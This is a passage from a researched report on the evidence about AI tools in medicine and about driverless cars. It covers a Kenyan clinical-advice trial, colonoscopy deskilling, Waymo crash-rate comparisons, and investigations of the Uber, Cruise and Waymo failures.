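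The trial therefore found no clear benefit, though it could easily have missed a modest one. The researchers had planned it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software that only comments on notes. They estimate that detecting a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Six patients died during the trial, and reviewers linked none of the deaths to the tool.

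The way officers used the advice probably limited its effect. A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these visits and ignored it in 23%. In 72% of the visits, the panel thought the officer had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice.

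The tool did lead to better notes, with 74% higher odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis. Reviewers who work from records can easily mistake better notes for better care, which may help explain why the earlier study found fewer errors while the trial found no clear drop in failures. Another possible reason is that most patients in primary care recover whether or not the diagnosis was right.

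Some benefits take longer than two weeks to appear. A clinical officer named Njeri told reporters that the tool had helped her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home, according to Michigan Public (2026). A specialist confirmed the defect. An infant with an undetected heart defect could seem well for 14 days, so the trial could have counted the visit as a success even if she had missed it. But one case isn't enough to estimate how often the tool helps or misleads clinical officers.

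### Doctors who get used to the help

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Neural networks help by marking suspicious spots on the video. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025) reported a 12.5% increase in the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The Hospitalist reported that the British COLO-DETECT trial also found more adenomas with AI. Using AI may also change how well doctors work without it.

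Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the result surprised Romańczyk, who attributed it partly to overreliance on AI.

The study was not a randomized trial, so other changes over the same period could have contributed to the drop, such as changes in the doctors' workload or in the kind of patient who got a colonoscopy without AI. The drop remained after adjustment for factors including age and sex, according to HMP Global Learning Network, but the researchers could not adjust for everything. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 doctors using one AI system, as The Decoder reported. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the study did not test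 the effect on trainees, who might never acquire the skill.

If the effect is real, the harm it does depends on how often doctors have to work without the network. In a hospital where the network is always on, staff would hardly notice the effect until the software failed. The effect would also distort future trials. If the doctors in a trial already use AI every day, their results without it may be worse than they once were, which would make the AI look more helpful than it is.

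### Different outcomes and old versions

The studies measured very different things, and only the Swedish and Kenyan trials followed what happened to real patients afterwards.

| Study | Design | Main outcome | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai eye clinics | Observation and interviews | Rejected images, delays, nurses' work | Google's network, around 2019 |
| MASAI | Randomized by patient | Cancers found at and between screenings | Transpara 1.7 |
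| Oxford chatbot study | Randomized by participant, written scenarios | Conditions named, action chosen | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ |
| ChatGPT Health study | Written cases, no users | Urgency rating | ChatGPT Health, early 2026 |
| Penda trial | Randomized by clinical officer | Treatment failure within 14 days | GPT-4o |
| Polish colonoscopy study | Before and after | Adenomas found without AI | One commercial system |

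None of these studies had deaths as its main outcome. Researchers often use a substitute that they can measure sooner, and a result is worth more when the substitute is closely tied to patients' health. Interval cancers are closely tied to health, but the Penda trial suggests that an appropriate diagnosis in the notes is a weaker substitute.

Most of the systems are also out of date. The Oxford researchers collected their data in 2024, and the Penda trial enrolled its patients in spring and summer 2025. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much more capable models. Adam Mahdi, one of the Oxford researchers, argues that AI systems need testing with real users just as new drugs need clinical trials, according to the University of Oxford (2026). But a drug stays the same for decades, while a developer may replace a model before the trial results come out. A trial like MASAI also has to wait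 about two years for interval cancers to appear, however good the model is.

Whether the older results still apply depends on what went wrong. In the Oxford study, the models could already give the right answers, so more medical knowledge would not have helped much, but better questions might have. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 37% of the newer models' prose answers included a question for the patient. Such questions could bring out details that the Oxford participants omitted. They might not help people recognize the right answer, and only another trial with people could show whether they do.

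Researchers can compare old and new versions of an image network by running both on the same stored cases, as the Norwegian study did with Transpara. Version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% for version 1.7, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). This is reassuring for a clinic relying on the MASAI trial after an update, as long as radiologists respond to the new version's scores in the same way.

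### From one workflow to another

A clinic that adopts the network from a successful trial without the trial's reading procedure may not get the same result. In MASAI, one radiologist instead of two read the examinations that the network gave a low score, so if the network wrongly gave a cancer a low score, the woman lost a second reader who might have seen it. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study kept both radiologists and added a network as an independent third reader, which could send an examination for further discussion even if neither radiologist had marked it. If that network misses a cancer, the woman is no worse off than under ordinary care, but its false alarms add to the radiologists' work. A network that rarely raises false alarms but misses some cancers could therefore be a good third reader but a poor replacement for the second.

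Rules and staffing also differ between countries. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that the German screening program requires two independent radiologists to read every mammogram. The program therefore could not adopt the Swedish procedure without changing its rules. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate. American patients might still benefit from better detection, but the system would not reduce a hospital's reading work.

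Results elsewhere could be better or worse than in Kenya. Penda already audits its officers' work and gives them regular feedback, which leaves fewer errors for a tool to catch. A rural clinic without such checks might benefit more, if its internet connection is reliable and its staff write notes detailed enough for the model to use.

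## Crash records of driverless cars

Nobody has run a randomized trial of driverless cars, but Waymo, a sister company of Google, has driven enough miles on public roads for researchers to compare its cars with human drivers. It runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than people driving in the same cities, and independent researchers have found the same. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, and there is hardly any evidence on other operators.

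### Which crashes to count

Researchers usually compare

crash rate = vehicles involved in crashes / miles driven

The crash rate for human drivers has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes if it is to be compared with a driverless fleet's. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so Waymo argues on its safety data page that 3.3 is the right comparison. If the lower figure were used, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous as them.

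Deciding what counts as a crash is harder. Since 2021 a federal order has required operators to report their cars' crashes, and until June 2025 this covered practically any contact, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only if somebody is hurt or the damage exceeds a threshold, often $1,000. Many don't do so even then, and about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

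Changes in reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Some of that drop probably came from the 2025 change to the order, which raised the reporting threshold.

### The independent study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published a study designed to get around this problem. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that did not happen on a public road, were not crashes, or happened while a person was driving, and two more that lacked a usable description.

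That left 736 incidents involving Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies. The researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes for 80, maybe for 79 and no for 577, and kept the 159 that were yes or maybe. Of those, 89 involved Waymo cars, including 64 in which the Waymo car had nobody at the wheel.

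Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles without a driver. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, at 0.28 per million miles against 1.49. The human figure excludes freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

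These results depend heavily on how the researchers sorted the incidents. The 736 incidents include 372 with a driverless Waymo. Counting all 372 would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 that the researchers were sure about would give 0.5, which is 88% below it. The first calculation is clearly unfair to Waymo because it compares incidents as minor as a scratched bumper with crashes reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues cautiously counted every "maybe" as a crash, but other readers of the same short and often redacted descriptions might have classified the incidents differently.

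| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin result means very little because it rests on two crashes. In San Francisco, the figure for human drivers includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, where the streets are denser. This probably makes Waymo's advantage there look smaller than it is. In Phoenix, Waymo's advantage may look larger than it is, because Arizona's reporting threshold of only $300 brought more human crashes into the police records.

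Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, although this figure is based on only two crashes. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. One would expect this pattern if the cars drive better, since drivers have much more control over hitting the vehicle ahead than over being hit from behind. Three crashes involved cyclists, slightly more than expected at the human rate, but far too few to draw a conclusion from.

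### Waymo's larger analysis

Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas up to the end of June 2026.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58.

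Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison also shows an 82% reduction without any correction, so the correction can't be the main reason for the lower crash rate.

The choice of roads matters more. Crash rates vary between neighborhoods, so Waymo weights the human rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used a plain average for the whole urban area. The table compares the two human rates for injury crashes.

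| City | IIHS, per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark without the correction for unreported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles the two methods agree almost exactly once the correction is removed. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high as the IIHS rate. This has a large effect on the total, because San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts. Using the IIHS rate for San Francisco in Waymo's calculation, with the correction kept, lowers the overall reduction from 82% to about 71%. Waymo's method is probably closer to the truth here, since its cars do drive on crowded city streets. But the 82% figure depends on one reasonable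 choice of method, so it is less certain than the finding that the reduction is large.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most. Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving cars built from 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference in claims. However, the study covered claims by third parties, so it can't show how much of the benefit to a car's own occupants comes from modern airbags and a stronger frame.

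### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. One can still calculate how high the rate could be, using the same method as the rule of three:

| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | Observed rate per 100 million miles | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.3 |

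Waymos have been involved in two fatal crashes. The first was in San Francisco in January 2025. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light when a Tesla hit the line of cars at 98 miles an hour, killing a person in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. The second was in Arizona in September 2025. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a Waymo was entering a parking lot when a motorcycle hit it from behind, and the rider was thrown in front of another car and died.

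A third death occurred in August 2026, after the period covered by the table. An SUV in Dallas struck a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo, Ardary (2026) reported in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*. The Los Angeles Times listed all three crashes in October and found that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. In November a crash involving two Waymo cars in Phoenix left one person with life-threatening injuries, Wong (2026) reported in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*.

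The human crash rate includes drivers who did nothing wrong, so a fair comparison also includes Waymo's blameless crashes, such as those in which its car was hit while standing at a red light.

In the IIHS data for the same urban areas, without freeways, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's observed rate is a third of that, but its upper limit of 2.3 is slightly higher than the human rate. At the human rate, one would expect six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, with about a 6% chance of two or fewer. The evidence therefore suggests fewer deaths but narrowly misses the usual standard of proof. The comparison is also imperfect because the human figure includes more driving on faster roads. At least 37% of the human crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 45 miles an hour or more, compared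 with 6% of Waymo's.

A different calculation gave Waymo a worse result. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles Waymo had driven by then by its two fatal crashes. He got one fatal crash per 64 million miles, while American drivers average about 80 million miles per death. The Waymo figure counts its vehicles in fatal crashes, but the human figure counts people killed. The San Francisco crash involved at least five vehicles, so a human rate that counted vehicles would have included it several times. By June 2026 the same calculation gave one fatal crash per 136 million miles. With so few deaths, a few good or bad months can reverse the comparison with human drivers.

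Raifman and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, think Waymo has driven too few miles to settle the question, and Waymo agrees that this is true for deaths. Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in spring 2026. At that pace it would need about eight more years, or fewer if its fleet keeps growing.

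### Empty cars, new software and remote staff

Koopman also points out that in California Waymo's cars are empty for about half their miles. A taxi with a human driver always has at least one person in it, so he would expect robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to occupants even if they crashed as often. Teoh and colleagues accept that this is one reason for the low injury rate. Of the 64 crashes they counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Of those 31, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the Waymo had passengers.

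Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the suggestion that empty cars explain most of the difference. A stricter calculation is to divide all of Waymo's injury crashes by only the miles driven with a passenger. If half the miles everywhere were empty, the rate would double to 1.34 per million miles, which is still 64% below Waymo's human benchmark.

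Koopman also suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after each major update, because an update can add a defect. Waymo says that it tests every major update in simulation and on the road before release, and that pooling data from different software versions is normal in research on car safety. Koopman's proposal would work well for injuries. In a month of 17 million miles, researchers would expect about 64 injury crashes at the human rate and 11 at Waymo's, so they could soon notice a large increase. It wouldn't work for deaths, because they would expect fewer than one a month even at the human rate.

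Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, objects that the figures don't show how much people help the cars. Waymo employs remote staff whom its cars can contact in confusing situations. Cummings argues that nobody should call a car safe without describing this "human babysitting". She has also suggested that the remote staff may have been part of the reason many Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo responds that the German safety company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance program and found that it followed good industry practice.

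The audit doesn't show how often remote staff prevent a crash. This hardly matters to a passenger choosing a ride today, because the crash rate already reflects the cars and the staff together. It matters more for predicting future crashes, because the past rate may no longer apply if the fleet grows faster than the staff, or if a power cut causes hundreds of requests at once.

Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Zipper in January that he had not seen any unbiased and transparent analysis of driverless cars. The later IIHS study comes closer to one, although its researchers still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions.

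### Which human drivers?

Teoh and colleagues think the human average is a legitimate benchmark, even though it includes bad drivers, because it shows what would change if Waymo replaced average drivers. They add that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo has also compared its software in simulations with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger. Nobody has a real-world crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road.

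A taxi passenger might prefer a comparison with professional drivers. In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College and Open Plans, a New York campaign group, reported that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. They later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*

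Even with perfect city data, the claim would have been weak, because it rested on three Waymo crashes, one of them the collision at the red light in San Francisco. If Waymo's true crash rate had been the same as New York's, the expected number of crashes would have been two, and the chance of three or more would have been about one in three. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's safety record encouraging but still asks for comparisons with professional drivers. That request is sensible, but Waymo says no public data cover both the crashes and the mileage of such drivers in enough detail.

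### Tesla and other operators

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin is much smaller than Waymo's. The company reported two crashes with injuries in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this is a good record, because Tesla does not publish its mileage. Two injury crashes would mean a rate of 4 per million miles if its cars had driven half a million miles in that time, but only 0.4 if they had driven 5 million. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25.

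Besides total mileage, researchers would need to know where and when the cars drove, and whether an employee was on board to take over. In October 2026 Tesla moved its closing time in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m., and Elon Musk explained that the company was still working on how to avoid pets in the dark. People crash more often late at night, so researchers would have to compare Tesla's cars with people driving at the same hours. Tesla also redacts the descriptions of its crashes in the federal reports, so researchers could not sort them as Teoh and colleagues sorted Waymo's.

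Other companies' records have similar gaps. Zoox, which belongs to Amazon, reported five injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, but without its mileage it is impossible to tell whether its cars are safer than Tesla's. Cruise, which General Motors has since closed, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS study and no usable mileage either. In China, Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the government does not publish crash data.

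IIHS recommends that the US government require every operator to report its miles by month and place, with separate figures for cars with and without a human supervisor. This would be a small addition to the federal order that already requires crash reports. Until operators report this data, the claim that driverless cars are safer than people applies only to Waymo.

### Why the results carried over

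Waymo's tests before and outside normal service were encouraging. In one study, its engineers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The road record is consistent with these results, since other people seem to have started all three fatal crashes in that record.

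Waymo's choices of where to drive and which sensors to use probably helped. Quartz (2026) notes that the company limited its cars to mild weather and to city roads it had mapped in advance, and kept them off freeways for most of the period. This kept the conditions in use close to those in testing. The cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and that Tesla does not use. With several kinds of sensor, a car can still respond correctly when one of them makes an error.

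Waymo also expanded slowly. Its cars drove only 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020, but 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco they went from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. The early cars drove so few miles that a serious software fault would have had little chance to hurt anyone, and engineers could correct it before the fleet grew. In Atlanta, one of the newer cities, Waymo's cars have had 87% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for the city, which is some evidence that the system can work safely in a new place.

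None of these studies isolates the effect of any one decision. Maps, lidar and a restricted area don't guarantee safety. Cruise also used all three, yet it withdrew its driverless cars in 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian.

### Harm outside the averages

Understanding AI's reporters read Waymo's accounts of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or a deployed airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was usually stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

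A crash rate can miss the harm from a driverless car's mistake when no other vehicle hits the car. In October 2025 a Waymo took a wrong route onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane. A driver going around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. No vehicle touched the Waymo, so Waymo's rules for its safety analysis exclude the crash. The exclusion matches police databases, which also leave out vehicles that were not hit, but it favors a car whose typical fault is obstructing traffic.

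Other harms involve no crash. DeLatte (2026) reports in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that a deputy had to get into an empty Waymo and drive it away because it was blocking emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion. If someone dies because a stopped car delayed an ambulance, the death will not appear in any crash database.

Total crashes could also rise if cheap robotaxis lead people to travel more by car. Zipper calculates that cars 20% safer than human drivers would cause 4% more crashes if they increased driving by 30% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). At the reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before injury crashes increased. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey adds risk however well the car drives.

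Past averages are also a poor guide to safety on roads and in weather where the cars have rarely driven. Waymo's benchmark covers surface streets in cities with almost no snow, and California barred its cars from freeways in November 2026, as CBS News reported in *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*. Human drivers make more mistakes, but cars that share software can all fail at the same time. In April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan at about the same time, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

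## Investigations of individual failures

A crash rate measures how often a fleet has accidents, but not why. To explain a single failure, investigators use logs, video and interviews to reconstruct the events that led to it. They can often work out where a different design or a more attentive person would have prevented the failure. They can't tell from one case how common that sequence of events is, because they chose the case after something had gone wrong and have no count of the times when nothing did. But one case is enough to refute a claim such as "the car brakes for every pedestrian it detects".

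### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published a detailed account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

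The road was dry and lit, and the car was going about 45 miles an hour. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | System's label for the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
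| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay in braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds, gradual slowdown planned |

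The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of that kind of object. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would probably continue along the lane. But whenever the system changed an object's label, it discarded the earlier positions. A few consecutive positions would have shown that the woman was walking toward the car's lane, but the system discarded them each time it relabeled her. It never labeled her a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for such people and operators said they encountered them routinely.

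The system detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, so that false alarms would not cause violent maneuvers. The operator got no warning when the delay began. By the time it ended, the braking that Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, and in that situation the system was designed only to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

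The one-second delay probably mattered less than the discarded positions. Uber capped braking at 7 meters per second squared and let it increase by only 5 meters per second squared each second, so the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the cap. If the car had started braking as soon as the system recognized the emergency, it would still have been going about 35 miles an hour at impact.

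Volvo's own emergency braking could have done much better, but Uber's system switched it off while driving the car, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank commands from both. In Volvo's simulations, its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact. It avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. After the crash, Uber and Volvo solved both problems and left the Volvo system on.

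The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. The company had cut the crew from two people to one the previous fall so that it could run more cars, and it rarely checked the video from the cameras facing its operators. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, after taking drugs that can impair judgment, as a contributing factor.

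An attentive driver would probably have avoided her or hit her more slowly. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car at 5 miles an hour could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, a distance the car would cover in almost ten seconds at 45 miles an hour. The officer presumably knew what to look for, but ordinary drivers also had a good record there. The area's ten-year crash history lists no injured pedestrians, though about 16,800 vehicles a day used that side of the road, or some 61 million over ten years if traffic was steady.

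Uber's fleet had driven the test route about 50,000 times. By the rule of three, that many trips without a death can't rule out a death rate of one in 17,000 trips. The company's 37 earlier incidents were little warning of the crash, since in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The simulation is good evidence that the engineers fixed this fault, but it is little help in predicting how the car would handle an unfamiliar fault.

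### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi had accurately detected and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The other car was one car length ahead in the next lane. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, and that the robotaxi slowed only slightly before hitting the woman.

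The robotaxi then stopped, but its software classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over to clear the lane, which would make sense after a scrape along the door, but the woman was pinned underneath. Fortune (2024) reported that it dragged her 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

A person who had just run over somebody would normally know it and stay put, though some drivers flee. Human drivers therefore compare badly in the first part of the crash, which one of them started, and well in the second, when the car moved again. A crash rate can't separate the two parts, because it counts one injury crash whether or not the car moves again.

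Cruise's staff had evidence of the dragging from the first night. A team at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos, and one person photographed a trail of blood on the street, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). In meetings with regulators, Cruise played or tried to play a video that included the dragging. Transmission problems kept some regulators from seeing that part, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

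According to a statement by Cruise, California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, partly because Cruise had not disclosed that its robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff.

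Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reviewed the disclosure and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Outsiders have had to rely heavily on that review and on Exponent's analysis, which Cruise published with redactions. Koopman (2024) drew on them for most of his study of the crash. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the law firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors and its report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions.

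### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In fall 2025 the Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing its buses. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

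Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). (In a software recall, the company updates the cars and reports the defect.) Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, a new software release changed how the cars predict the movements of other road users. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road, which the feature had not caused before the update. Koopman proposes restarting a fleet's mileage count after each major update because of defects like this.

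Waymo recorded the first known case on September 22 and had corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars by November 17. It attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions, so the fault would not have shown up in a crash rate.

The correction did not end the violations. By December 1 the Austin district had counted a 20th violation, and Waymo had refused the district's request to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked in November 2026, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

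Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer said the update had made its cars better than people at handling stopped buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The company also reviewed human violation rates, according to the recall report. Neither source gives a figure. To check the claim, researchers would need to know how many stopped buses the cars and human drivers each encountered. They would also need to consider how people react, because a child who sees a car stop may start to cross. Stopping and then driving on could therefore be more dangerous than the number of violations implies. Waymo says the cars' systems for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working throughout.

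### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

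The 13 cases happened on only three days, and the cars share software, so the cases may be closer to three independent failures than to 13.

Waymo suspended freeway driving, began updating the software on June 16 and started to resume freeway service on June 25. But from October 1, its cars entered closed freeway lanes another 11 times, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a French version of a Reuters report. Three of these incidents occurred on November 9, three days after the company changed its operating rules to keep cars away from such lanes.

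California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, the department cited three cars that entered a construction zone on November 5 and one that tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

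The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerns intersections where police direct traffic, and followed a collision in May. Waymo had finished the update for the second recall on November 6.

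The June update may still have helped. Waymo expanded its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), so its cars may have encountered many more closures in the fall than in the spring. Without a count of the closures they handled correctly, nobody can compare the failure rates before and after the update.

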